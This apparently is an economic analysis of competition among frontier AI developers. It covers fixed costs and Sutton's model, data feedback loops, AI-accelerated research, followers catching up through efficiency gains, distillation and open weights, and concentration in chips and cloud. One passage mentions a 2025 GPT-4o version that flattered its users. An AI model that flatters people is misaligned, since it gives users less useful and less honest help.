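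In the third quarter, however, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure grew faster than its revenue. Revenue rose 47 percent to $17 billion, after rising 144 percent the quarter before, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Compute and infrastructure spending rose by more than 70 percent to nearly $10 billion, or about 58 cents per dollar of revenue. Anthropic attributed its return to an operating loss mainly to compute bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. This is only one quarter, and some of the extra compute served customers, but developers cannot rely on market growth to outpace costs indefinitely.

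No developer publishes its exact fixed cost, so the table below applies Sutton's formula to a range of plausible values. The market size for 2025 is the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, and for late 2026 it is the sum of their annual run rates.

| Market | Fixed cost per developer | Developers supported |
|---|---|---|
| $17.7 billion (2025) | $4.1 billion, Anthropic's training bill in 2025 | 2 |
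| $151 billion (late 2026) | $4.1 billion, if the bill had not risen | 6 |
| $151 billion (late 2026) | $16.4 billion, if it rose as fast as Anthropic's compute spending | 3 |
| $151 billion (late 2026) | $25 billion, half of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 | 2 |

The first row matches what happened in 2025, when more than two companies competed and the two largest both lost money. The earlier example of five developers combined a 2026 market with a 2025 training bill, and using a more current bill reduces the number to two or three. These estimates are low because they omit the revenue of Google and every other developer, and assume that every surviving developer spends as much as the leaders.

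Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about 10 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined. Based on the August figure of $105 billion, the six average less than $2 billion each, which is less than half of what Anthropic spent on training in 2025. Yet several of them release models that are close to the frontier. They must be producing these models much more cheaply or covering the cost from other businesses and investors, and probably both.

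### Competition on quality

Sutton's larger point was that in some industries firms choose their fixed costs, which this section has so far treated as given. If customers readily switch to a better product, each firm has a reason to spend more on quality, and its rivals have to follow. A bigger market raises the return on this spending, so firms spend more as the market grows. The additional revenue then funds higher spending by the existing firms and leaves no room for new ones.

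This changes the arithmetic. Suppose that customers buy whatever offers the most quality for the price, and that raising quality by 1 percent raises a firm's fixed cost by *β* percent. If firms choose quality first and then compete as before, the number that can survive satisfies

*N* + 1/*N* − 2 = *β*/2

The formula no longer includes market size. With *β* = 2 the market supports two firms, and with *β* = 6.4 it supports five, whether customers spend $100 billion or $1 trillion. The earlier square-root formula applies in small markets, where firms spend only the minimum needed to take part. Once the market is large enough for the race to start, further growth adds few or no firms.

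A higher *β* makes quality more expensive but leaves room for more firms, because a leader gains little by outspending the others when improvements cost so much, and so stops sooner. This gives some support to Goldstein and Salib, who cite the scaling laws, the regular relationship between training compute and performance. Under these laws, doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more compute. Five firms can survive if doubling quality costs 100 times as much (a *β* of about 6.6), but only three can if it costs ten times as much (a *β* of about 3.3).

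The weak step is inferring quality from performance, because Sutton defines quality as what customers will pay for. A model that completes 95 percent of a long task may be worth little to a company that needs all of it done, and a small improvement could then be worth a great deal. Where this is true, extra spending earns more, *β* is lower, and fewer developers survive.

Spending on frontier AI looks much like a race. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the cost of compute for frontier systems roughly tripled every year for 15 years, even though computing was becoming cheaper. Developers used the savings to train larger models. Rising costs have already pushed out some weaker developers. In 2024, Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI as part of a $650 million licensing deal. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google did so with Character.ai. Korinek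 and Vipra think the startups' prospects of paying for ever larger models played an important part in these deals.

Goldstein and Salib imagine a nineteenth century in which the cost of laying railway track halved every eight months, which is roughly how fast the cost of training a model of a given quality has fallen. A second railway could then open a few years later for a fraction of the price. The comparison holds for a developer content to match an older model, but not for one that wants to stay at the frontier, because the best model keeps getting more expensive to train. Whether training costs are a barrier to entry depends largely on how many customers are satisfied with last year's quality.

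Staying at the frontier now requires very large spending commitments. Nolan reports from Anthropic's amended prospectus that the company has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, which is about 11 times its annual run rate in November. Much of the capacity will serve customers, and although inference is normally a running cost, a firm that commits to pay for years of computing makes part of that cost fixed. If demand falls short, it will have spare capacity and a strong reason to cut prices. Price competition could then intensify when developers can least afford it. Price cuts and discounts already reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million in the third quarter. With $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, the company can absorb such reductions for some time, but an entrant would have to raise money on a similar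 scale from investors.

### Market tipping and user data

Large fixed costs limit the number of firms but don't determine which ones survive. A market tips when a small lead reinforces itself until one firm pulls away and the rest give up. Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s, many of which competed fiercely at a loss for years before a few winners began to earn monopoly profits. They name four causes of tipping: economies of scale and scope, network effects, feedback from users' data, and users' habit of staying with a familiar product.

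Network effects in the ordinary sense are weak in AI. A social network is worth more to its members when their friends join, but a person who uses ChatGPT gains almost nothing directly when a neighbour signs up. The stronger argument is that a popular model collects more conversations, which its developer uses to improve the next version, and the better version attracts more users. Narechania adds that the first product in a market gets recent and relevant data from real customers before any competitor does.

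Whether this loop produces a monopoly depends on how quickly additional data loses its value. If the billionth conversation teaches a model nearly as much as the thousandth, the largest firm keeps pulling ahead. If returns diminish quickly, a smaller rival gains more from each new user than the leader does. Joshua Gans, an economist whom Korinek and Vipra cite, shows that in that case learning from data can favour the firm that is behind.

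Goldstein and Salib think the returns from user data fall off fast and that more of it may eventually do harm. In 2025 OpenAI had trouble with a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and Goldstein and Salib take this as a sign that too much training on people's preferences makes a model less useful. Their main argument is that developers now improve models chiefly through reinforcement learning. The developer gives a model a hard problem whose answer a computer can check, such as a mathematics question. The model makes many attempts, and training adjusts its parameters so that the reasoning behind the successful ones becomes more likely. This requires a large supply of good problems and virtual environments for the model to practise in, which engineers can build without any users.

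Market results give this view some support. ChatGPT has far more consumer use than Claude, yet Anthropic leads in spending by corporate customers and has the top-ranked public model, which should have been very difficult if user conversations were the decisive input.

The argument is weaker for work whose results a computer cannot easily check. Goldstein and Salib give the example of a model learning an electrician's job by watching through a camera and directing a person's hands, and they accept that data from such use could become important. Data from AI agents may become important sooner. A developer whose agents carry out millions of tasks for companies can see what those companies want done and where the agents fail, and it can build its practice problems accordingly, while a rival without customers has to guess. The size of this advantage is unknown, but it would go to the firms with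 the most business customers and would help the developer of a popular free chatbot less.

### Models that speed up research

The second loop does not depend on users. Korinek and Vipra argue that a laboratory with better internal models than its rivals will build the next generation faster, because those models already help with programming and other research. The lead then grows with each generation, unless further progress becomes harder too quickly. In the extreme case, a model improves itself without human help and its owner gains a large monopoly. The best evidence when they wrote was modest. Google had said that AI produced more than a quarter of the company's new code.

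As AI-assisted research speeds up progress, a laboratory can fall further behind its rival in capability even if the delay between them stays the same. Suppose two laboratories follow the same path six months apart. If capability on some scale doubles every year, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If AI-assisted research shortens the doubling time to three months, the leader is four times as capable. Customers could then choose between firms because of a delay they barely notice today.

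*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the prospectus, describes "closing the loop", meaning using AI to improve AI, as the core of Anthropic's business plan. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. This is good evidence of what the company is spending its money on, but much weaker evidence that the loop already works. The account includes no measurement of how much faster research has become, and companies must warn investors in a prospectus about anything that might make the business fail.

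The gaps between released models on LM Arena were still narrowing in September 2026, which is evidence against a loop dominating the market by then. A loop could still have started since, or could be running on models that a laboratory has not yet released.

The supply of chips may slow the loop. In 2024 most of OpenAI's research and development compute went to research and experiments, with a smaller part going to the final training of models. An AI system that proposes ten times as many experiments is of limited use to a laboratory that can run only twice as many. But the same limit would favour the richest developers. Today a laboratory needs both chips and scarce researchers to make progress. If AI takes over much of the researchers' work, money spent on chips will buy progress more directly, which in Sutton's model means a lower *β* and fewer surviving firms. Laboratories with less money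 could still keep up if AI mainly helped them make better use of the chips they already have, but they would need research models about as good as the leaders', which the leaders have little reason to sell early.

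## How later entrants catch up with the leaders

A follower is a developer that matches the leaders' capability some months later at lower cost. Followers are a large part of why rising training costs have not yet left the market to one or two firms. They can use better algorithms and data than the leader had, train on the outputs of a stronger model (distillation), or build on weights someone else has published. A follower can combine these methods.

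### The leader's short window

Goldstein and Salib argue that a leader can charge monopoly prices only briefly. While only one firm's model can do a job, customers who need it done must pay what the firm asks. The price falls once a follower's model can do it too. By this reasoning, after GPT-5's release, monopoly prices were possible only for work that GPT-5 could do and no open-weight model could. They think this may be close to ideal, because brief profits reward the firms that advance the frontier and followers then compete those profits away.

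A developer that spends $1 billion on a model and has four months before competitors match it must earn $250 million a month above running costs to recover the money in that time. With an eight-month lead, it needs $125 million a month. But a short lead can still be lucrative in a large market. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a period about as long as the current lead over the best open-weight model. It would have earned some of that revenue without any lead, but a lead of a few months is clearly worth far more than it was in 2023.

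### Better algorithms and data

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by the compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of capability. The eight-month halving time that Goldstein and Salib use is a 2024 estimate. If the price of compute stays the same, a training run that first cost *F* will cost, after *t* months,

cost = *F* × (1/2)^(*t*/8)

If efficiency gains halve the cost of a training run every eight months, a $1 billion run costs about $595 million after six months and $125 million after two years. The six-month figure is hard to reconcile with Goldstein and Salib's claim that matching the best model six months later is cheap. For the claim to hold, either efficiency must improve faster than this or followers must have other help.

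Newer estimates suggest faster progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls tenfold per year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tracks only the models that had reached each level with the least compute to date.

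| Fall in compute per year | Halving time | $1 billion run after six months | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end of Epoch AI's range) | 12 months | $707 million | $250 million |
| 2.8-fold (the 2024 estimate) | 8 months | $595 million | $125 million |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's best guess) | 3.6 months | $316 million | $10 million |
| 60-fold (MIRI) | 2 months | $129 million | $0.3 million |

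The bottom right figure is hard to believe, which is a good reason not to extend so steep a trend for two years. The estimates that Epoch AI collected range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) found that uncertainty about this rate added more uncertainty to a forecast of whether AI research will accelerate itself than all the other inputs combined. Data are scarce, and some methods assume that every laboratory has equally good techniques at any given date. A newcomer may not have them, so an industry-wide average could overstate its prospects.

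How much algorithmic progress helps later entrants also depends on where the gains come from. Epoch AI suspects that most come from better data, such as carefully filtered web pages and text written by other models, which a newcomer with modest funds can buy or make. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) instead attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to replacing an older network design with the transformer and to better balancing model size and training data. Both changes improve efficiency more in larger training runs. The transformer's advantage over the older design was 6.3-fold in a small experiment and 26-fold in one with 30 times the compute. These experiments were tiny by commercial standards, and the extrapolation to full-size models covers five orders of magnitude. If the trend holds, a follower that trains on a small scale gains less than the averages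 suggest.

Efficiency gains also make models cheaper to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. It attributed a drop of about threefold a year to better algorithms, after looking only at open models and adjusting for cheaper hardware.

### Almost as good for a tenth of the compute

A follower can also save money by accepting a slightly worse model. The scaling laws that Goldstein and Salib cite come from work that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020. They describe how a model's loss, its error in predicting the next token, falls as training compute grows. The loss is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. With *L* for loss and *C* for compute, the relationship is roughly

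*L* ∝ *C*^(−0.05)

Measured by loss, a large lead in compute gives only a small advantage. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute has a loss about 12 percent higher (10^0.05 ≈ 1.12), and halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute (2^20).

A small change in loss can mean a large change in ability. Loss is an average over all tokens, including many that no model could predict, such as the digits of a stranger's telephone number. Suppose the loss is 2.0, of which 1.5 is unavoidable. A 12 percent rise takes the loss to 2.24 and the avoidable part from 0.5 to 0.74, an increase of nearly half. The avoidable part includes the loss on tokens that decide whether an answer is right, such as a digit in a calculation.

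Mistakes also accumulate over long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes a 100-step task about 37 percent of the time. At 98 percent per step, that falls to about 13 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, since no fixed rule converts loss into errors per step, but they show why a customer might notice a difference that looks trivial on a graph of loss. Kaplan's law also covers only the stage of training where a model learns to predict text. Developers now get much of their progress from reinforcement learning, and according to Epoch AI there is too little public data on that stage to work out a reliable trend.

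### The case of DeepSeek V3

The best-known follower is DeepSeek, which released its V3 model in late 2024, 21 months after GPT-4. DeepSeek reported that the final training run cost just over $5 million, compared with more than $100 million for GPT-4. V3 was much better than GPT-4 and only slightly behind OpenAI's best model of the time. If costs had halved every eight months, GPT-4's would have fallen to about $16 million by then, so DeepSeek's reported cost was about a third of what that trend implies.

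*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) describes how the design of DeepSeek's V3 saved compute. V3 is a mixture of experts, a network in which a small component sends each token to the few parts best suited to it. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, about 5.5 percent, for any one token. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of the more usual 16-bit ones, and it published both methods.

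The $5 million excludes the earlier research and experiments that DeepSeek needed to develop its training method. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI had such costs too, and that anyone can now train a model of V3's quality for about $5 million. That is a good answer for the next firm, which can read about the method, but it gives little indication of how much DeepSeek itself had to spend to become a serious rival.

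Models more recent than V3 show a similar pattern. In Epoch AI's index of general capability, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026, close to the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh of GPT-5's training compute, though its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Even if efficiency across the field improved tenfold a year, that would explain only a threefold saving over those months. GPT-5 may have used less compute than estimated, Moonshot may have aimed its training at the kinds of questions benchmarks contain, or it may have used distillation.

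### Distillation

To distil a model, a developer writes questions that cover the skills it wants and sends them to a stronger model, the teacher. It keeps the good answers and trains its own model, the student, to reproduce them. If the teacher writes out its reasoning, the student can learn the steps as well as the result. A developer that holds the teacher's weights can also train the student to match the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token, which carry more information than the chosen token alone.

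Distillation can save a great deal of compute. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the language model BERT's ability while using 3 percent of the compute. Its developers had full access to BERT, whereas a rival working through an API sees less of the model it is copying. But at Claude Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, a billion tokens of answers cost $40,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of a training run.

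Leaders object to distillation because they pay to discover how to do something, and a rival can then buy worked examples from them at the retail price. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that US administration officials have accused Chinese companies of copying American frontier models. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a public letter that Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other companies signed in July, defends distillation as a widely used technique. The signatories concede that unlawful extraction from closed models is a legitimate concern, and they want narrow legal and commercial remedies for it.

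It is difficult to draw a line between testing and copying, because a developer that compares its own product with a competitor's may send much the same requests as one that copies the competitor through distillation. The two differ mostly in the contract terms and in how the developer later uses the answers. If distillation let followers copy any new ability within weeks, leaders would have trouble recovering the cost of developing it. Stopping it completely, however, would let leaders keep their advantage for longer and make followers pay for more of the research themselves.

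### Building on published weights

Open weights let a firm skip most of the training because it can download a finished model, continue training it on its own data, and pay only for the extra work. Constellation Research quotes an August 2026 report in which Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, 4.7 times as many as from Meta's Llama repositories. Developers were adding 180 to 210 a day. Fortune (2026) reports that Alibaba claims more than 300,000, presumably using a broader definition.

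Few of these derivatives compete with Qwen, let alone with Claude. Many are compressed copies that fit on smaller machines, or versions adjusted for one task. They show that open weights let many people work with a near-frontier model without training one, which also makes open weights valuable to researchers in poorer countries. But a firm that builds this way still depends on Alibaba for the next big improvement unless it learns to train large models itself.

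### How far behind open models are

Open-weight models are the easiest followers to track, since anyone can test them. Raschka measured each one's lag from the date a closed public model first reached the same score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, so the lag shows no obvious downward trend.

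Mozilla compared models by the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that they can complete with a 50% success rate. On this measure, open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months. The task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so the best closed model can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long as the best open model can. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives results for particular skills.

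| What is compared | Date in 2026 | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, best open model (Raschka) | 3 December | 93 days |
| General ability, best American open model (Raschka) | 3 December | 177 days |
| General ability, average lag (Epoch AI) | From January | 4 months |
| Length of tasks (Mozilla) | September | 4.4 months |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September | About 7 months |
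| Cybersecurity (Epoch AI) | October | 6 to 7 months |

Mozilla also estimates that task length is doubling faster for open models, every 3.9 months, which would close the gap in about 11 months if both trends continued. The broader indexes don't show the gap closing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the general gap was slightly wider than in October 2025, even though the leading developers as a group had moved closer together on LM Arena.

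The true gap may be larger than four months. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot see or train for. It found that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Poor hosting of open models could explain some of the difference, though several of the private testers choose their hosts carefully. A lag of four to eight months is a fair summary for most demanding work.

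A model half a year behind the leaders had little commercial use in early 2025, but by the summer of 2026 such a model was good enough to threaten their margins. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, whereas Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 can handle many of the coding and agent tasks that drive Anthropic's growth.

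### Why firms give weights away

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-period economic model to explain why a developer might let anyone download an AI model that was expensive to build. An established developer sets its fee and its degree of openness, which covers documentation and tools as well as weights. A customer firm adapts the AI model into a product. In the second period, a rival arrives with a low fee, and the customer decides whether to switch.

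Openness makes the developer's model cheaper to adapt, so the customer uses it more. But published tools and know-how make the rival's model cheaper to adapt later. Against this, the customer has gained experience that is useful only with the first developer's model. If *k* is the strength of that experience, the customer stays when

*k* × first-period use ≥ first-period openness

The developer then has three sensible strategies. It can "harvest", charging a high fee with full openness and accepting that the customer will leave. It can "defend" by keeping the high fee and publishing less. Or it can "dominate" by cutting the fee, so that the customer uses the model heavily and gains enough experience to stay even though much is public. With the values from one of Xu and colleagues' illustrations, the best choice changes as follows:

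| Strength of experience, *k* | Best strategy | First-period fee | Openness (maximum 1.5) | Customer later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.5 | Leaves |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | Stays |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.29 | Stays |

Openness therefore falls and then rises as customers become more attached. A law requiring full openness could backfire. In the last row, the customer would be certain to leave under such a law, so the developer would return to the high fee. First-period use would fall by 39 percent and second-period use would rise by 9 percent. Whether the public gains depends on which effect is worth more.

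The model treats the competing AI systems as equally capable, which fits followers better than leaders. It also assumes the developer controls the price of its hosted service. Once weights are public, other hosts can undercut that price, so the high fee in the first row would be hard to collect. As a compromise, Alibaba publishes many Qwen models and sells hosting for them, but Epoch AI's data list the larger Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an API.

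Some companies gain from open weights without training a leading model. The signatories of the July letter argue that open models cut costs, strengthen competition and protect customers from being locked in to one supplier. Many of them also sell things that are in more demand when models are cheap. Nvidia sells chips, Microsoft rents out computing capacity, and the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups that would otherwise pay frontier prices. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) records that the list of signatories had grown to 235 companies by August, including OpenAI.

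Anthropic is the most prominent sceptic of releasing model weights. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a developer cannot recall or update weights once they are out. That concern is genuine, but Anthropic also has the most to lose from free substitutes because it has the largest share of corporate spending. A developer in second or third place loses little revenue by giving its model away, since few customers would pay much for it, and gains users, outside improvements and a reputation that helps with hiring.

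### Where catching up fails

A follower that is four months behind puts little pressure on prices if customers want only the best model. Suppose a finished programming task is worth $100 to a company. A leading model costs $5 per attempt and succeeds 80 percent of the time, while an open model costs $1 and succeeds 70 percent of the time. The average gain is $75 with the leading model and $69 with the open one, so the company does better with the more expensive model. For a task worth $10, the gains are $3 and $6, and the open model is the better choice. This would help explain why open models account for a much larger share of the tokens American companies use than of their spending.

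Goldstein and Salib's argument has a gap. Each period of monopoly may be short, but a leader that keeps releasing better models gets a new one with each release. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 after 64 days, and a month later Anthropic's Fable 5.2 was at the top of the same index. Followers and rivals together keep the market competitive if different firms take turns in the lead. But if the same firm leads every time, it can earn monopoly profits on the most valuable work for years.

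Leaders can also make it harder for others to catch up. Outsiders cannot distil a model that its developer uses only internally. Withholding a model loses the developer sales, which limits the practice while competition is strong. Withholding becomes more attractive if a model is worth more as a research tool than as a product. A developer that does release its model can hide the model's reasoning, restrict the strongest version to approved customers, or close accounts that send suspicious volumes of requests. These measures mostly slow copying rather than stop it, because many customers receive a popular model's answers.

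The supply of open weights depends on a few firms that may stop releasing them. Meta had been the company most closely associated with open models, but it launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without weights, an architecture paper or a public account of its methods, according to *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. It has since released an open version with conditions attached. A follower that reaches the frontier has a good reason to keep its weights private, since customers will then pay for its models. Government rules on Chinese models could also cut off supply. The weights already in circulation would remain available, but they would fall further behind the frontier over time.

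## How control of chips, cloud and customers can shut rivals out

Published methods and open weights help a developer catch up only if it can also get chips, a data centre to run them in and a way to reach customers. Many of the companies that control these now build models too, so a developer may depend on a competitor for computing power, access to customers or both.

### The supply chain from minerals to users

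Developers rent much of their compute from cloud companies, which run the data centres. The cloud companies buy AI accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic, mostly from Nvidia. Nvidia designs the chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC prints the circuits and joins them to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a step called advanced packaging. Printing the finest circuits requires extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML makes. The supply chain starts with refined materials such as gallium, a metal used in chips.

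Akimitsu measured concentration at each step as of July 2026:

| Step | Largest share | HHI | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | Top three firms, 63% | 1,410 | Revenue, as a proxy for installed compute |
| Chip design software | Top three firms, 74% | 2,030 | Commercial estimate |
| High-bandwidth memory | One firm, about 57% | 4,174 | Commercial estimate |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | Commercial estimate |
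| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | ASML, 100% | About 10,000 | Sole supplier |
| Gallium production | China, 99% | 9,804 | Official US statistics, by country |

Like the OpenRouter index, these scores are lower bounds, because Akimitsu adds nothing for suppliers that a source groups as "other". This makes little difference for packaging, where TSMC's 90 percent share alone produces the score of 8,100 (90²). If a single company held the other 10 percent, the score would be 8,200.

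Akimitsu also grades each figure as measured, derived, modelled or a proxy. The cloud figure and the OpenRouter figure for model usage are proxies. The gallium score is derived from the US Geological Survey's production figures. For accelerators, Akimitsu gives only the leading firm's share, 86 percent, which alone would put the index at 7,396 or more.

A developer that one cloud company turns away can try another, if there is spare capacity. Replacing the largest memory maker would be much harder, because the index implies that the other two have only about 22 and 21 percent of the market. If TSMC stopped packaging chips, there would be almost no new accelerators. If ASML refused to supply TSMC, the effects would take longer to appear, because TSMC could keep using the machines it already has.

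China's government controls the main supply of gallium. It put exports under licence in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024, and the price outside China rose sharply. Akimitsu argues that dependence on China comes from industrial history rather than geology. Bauxite, the ore of aluminium, contains traces of gallium that refiners can recover when they process the ore. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan each stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared. Western refiners still process about a third of the world's alumina, an intermediate product of bauxite, but recover almost none of the gallium in it. They could add recovery equipment to existing plants, but not quickly enough to help in a sudden shortage.

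### Why a cheap input can stop production

How much an input's price matters depends on its share of the product's cost. If a product costs *C* per unit and uses a quantity *x* of an input with price *p*, the input's cost share is

*θ* = *px*/*C*

When the price rises by Δ*p* and the quantity used stays the same, the cost of the product rises by *x*Δ*p*. Dividing by *C* gives the proportional increase:

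Δ*C*/*C* = *θ* × Δ*p*/*p*

A 10 percent rise in the price of an input that makes up half of a manufacturer's costs raises total cost by 5 percent. The increase is smaller if the manufacturer can use less of the input when it becomes expensive.

Akimitsu concludes that a concentrated mineral supply threatens the AI industry through shortages rather than higher prices. Suppose an accelerator costs $10,000 to make and contains $1 worth of gallium. If gallium becomes ten times as expensive, the accelerator costs $9 more to make, an increase of 0.09 percent. But if the manufacturer cannot get any gallium, it cannot make the accelerator at all.

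Servers account for 60 percent of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data centre, according to Epoch AI research that Akimitsu cites. A 20 percent increase in server prices would therefore raise the total by 12 percent, enough to hurt a developer whose rivals pay less.

### When a supplier gains by refusing

Akimitsu's view that the competitive risk is greatest at the start of the supply chain is a good guide to how easily supply could fail, but a poorer one to which developers might be shut out. To shut out a rival, a supplier must be able to single it out and profit from its difficulties. ASML has no AI model to promote, and a shortage of its machines would hurt every developer that needs the chips. Cloud companies with their own models fit the description much better, even though the cloud has the lowest score in the table. Governments are an exception because they don't need a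 profit motive and can cut off another country's developers for political reasons.

Suppose a cloud company earns $2 billion a year from renting compute to an independent developer with $10 billion in revenue. The cloud company also sells its own model, with a 40 percent profit margin. If it cuts the developer off and wins a fraction *d* of the developer's business, refusal pays when

*d* × $10 billion × 0.4 > $2 billion

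so it must win more than half of that business. If the developer can move to another cloud, hardly any business changes hands and the cloud company simply loses a customer. Refusal makes sense only if the developer has nowhere else to go and its customers see the cloud company's model as the best substitute. Even then, a cloud company could avoid an open refusal by raising prices or delivering capacity late.

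A cloud company that owns 15 percent of a developer has less reason to refuse to supply it, because the company would bear 15 percent of any resulting loss in the developer's value. For the same reason, it has less to gain from competing hard against the developer on price.

### Cloud companies that build models

In 2024, Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft, which was then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was developing competing models, could use that position to "strangle" OpenAI. Control of data raises a similar problem. Google and Meta train models on material from their own platforms, such as YouTube and Instagram, while data-rich companies restrict the web crawlers that other developers use to collect text.

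Kshirsagar, in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, points out that a cloud company can also use the number and type of requests its customers' applications send to see which ones are growing. It can then build a competing product. Railways had no such information about the farms they served, and they rarely went into farming.

Sources differ somewhat on how concentrated the cloud market is. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a law article, calls it highly concentrated in Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, has warned that three companies control two-thirds of AI compute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025). This is close to the 63 percent in Akimitsu's data. Yet Akimitsu's index of 1,410 is below the American threshold of 1,800, because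 many smaller firms share the rest of the market. But the revenue figures cover cloud infrastructure in general, and a small firm that hosts websites may have no large cluster of accelerators to rent. A frontier developer therefore probably has less choice than the index suggests.

Anthropic's success is the best evidence that an AI developer can depend on cloud companies without being shut out of the market. Fortune (2026) reported in June that its investors include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. All four train their own models, yet Anthropic leads in corporate API spending, while Google's share fell by more than half in a year. This is the opposite of what one would expect if Google had been trying to deny Anthropic compute.

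Anthropic does not rely on a single supplier. Kshirsagar describes it as running mainly on Amazon's cloud, but an analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says it now spreads its compute across Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others, which gives it more room for error than a smaller laboratory has. A start-up with only one cloud contract is much more vulnerable to pressure from its provider.

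Anthropic has made long spending commitments in exchange for this security, but its own customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology firms, argues that cloud companies are best placed to win the AI race because developers need more and more of what they sell. A cloud company can therefore profit from a rival's growth, which gives it a good reason to keep the rival as a customer.

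### Scarce chips and circular investment

When chips are scarce, the chip maker decides who gets them first, and a late delivery can do almost as much damage as a refusal. Mozilla estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind closed ones, and that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. If a developer 4.4 months behind the leader waited six more months for chips, and its next model was delayed by as long, it would be 10.4 months behind. The leader's models could then handle tasks about 3.7 times as long as the follower's could, instead of 1.7 times.

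Nvidia is in a particularly strong position because it supplies developers, invests in some of them and trains its own models. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) describes the investments as circular financing, in which one company invests in another, which uses the money to buy from the first. Suppliers have long lent money to their customers, but Ramzanali thinks that buying shares in them on this scale is new.

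Suppose a chip maker buys $10 billion of a developer's shares, and the developer spends the money on chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chip maker has in effect swapped chips for shares, at a net cost of $3 billion. The developer gets its chips without raising money from anyone else, while a rival without such a backer must raise the full $10 billion from investors to buy the same chips.

These deals can also help competition by paying for a newcomer's entry. A chip maker does better with many customers than with a few powerful ones, especially when the largest are designing their own chips. Ramzanali's main worry is that financial trouble at one of the largest AI, cloud and chip companies can spread quickly to the rest, because they own parts of one another.

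### How Google's chips compete with Nvidia's

Integration can also create competition. Google designs its own accelerators, called Tensor Processing Units, and trains its models on them. Amazon and Microsoft have followed, partly to protect themselves against Nvidia's dominance (Fortune, 2025). Amazon promised that its Trainium3 system would have more than four times the computing power of the previous version. These companies could challenge Nvidia because they had enough work of their own to use the new chips fully, whereas an independent chip start-up would have had to find customers first.

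Integration can also lower prices, because it removes a second markup. Suppose compute costs $20 a unit to produce and customers buy 100 − *P* units at a price of *P* dollars. A single monopolist that makes the chips and rents them out would charge $60, sell 40 units and earn $1,600. If one monopolist makes the chips and another rents them out, the chip maker charges $60, the cloud company adds $20, and customers buy only 20 units at $80. The two firms together earn $1,200, so separation leaves the firms and their customers worse off.

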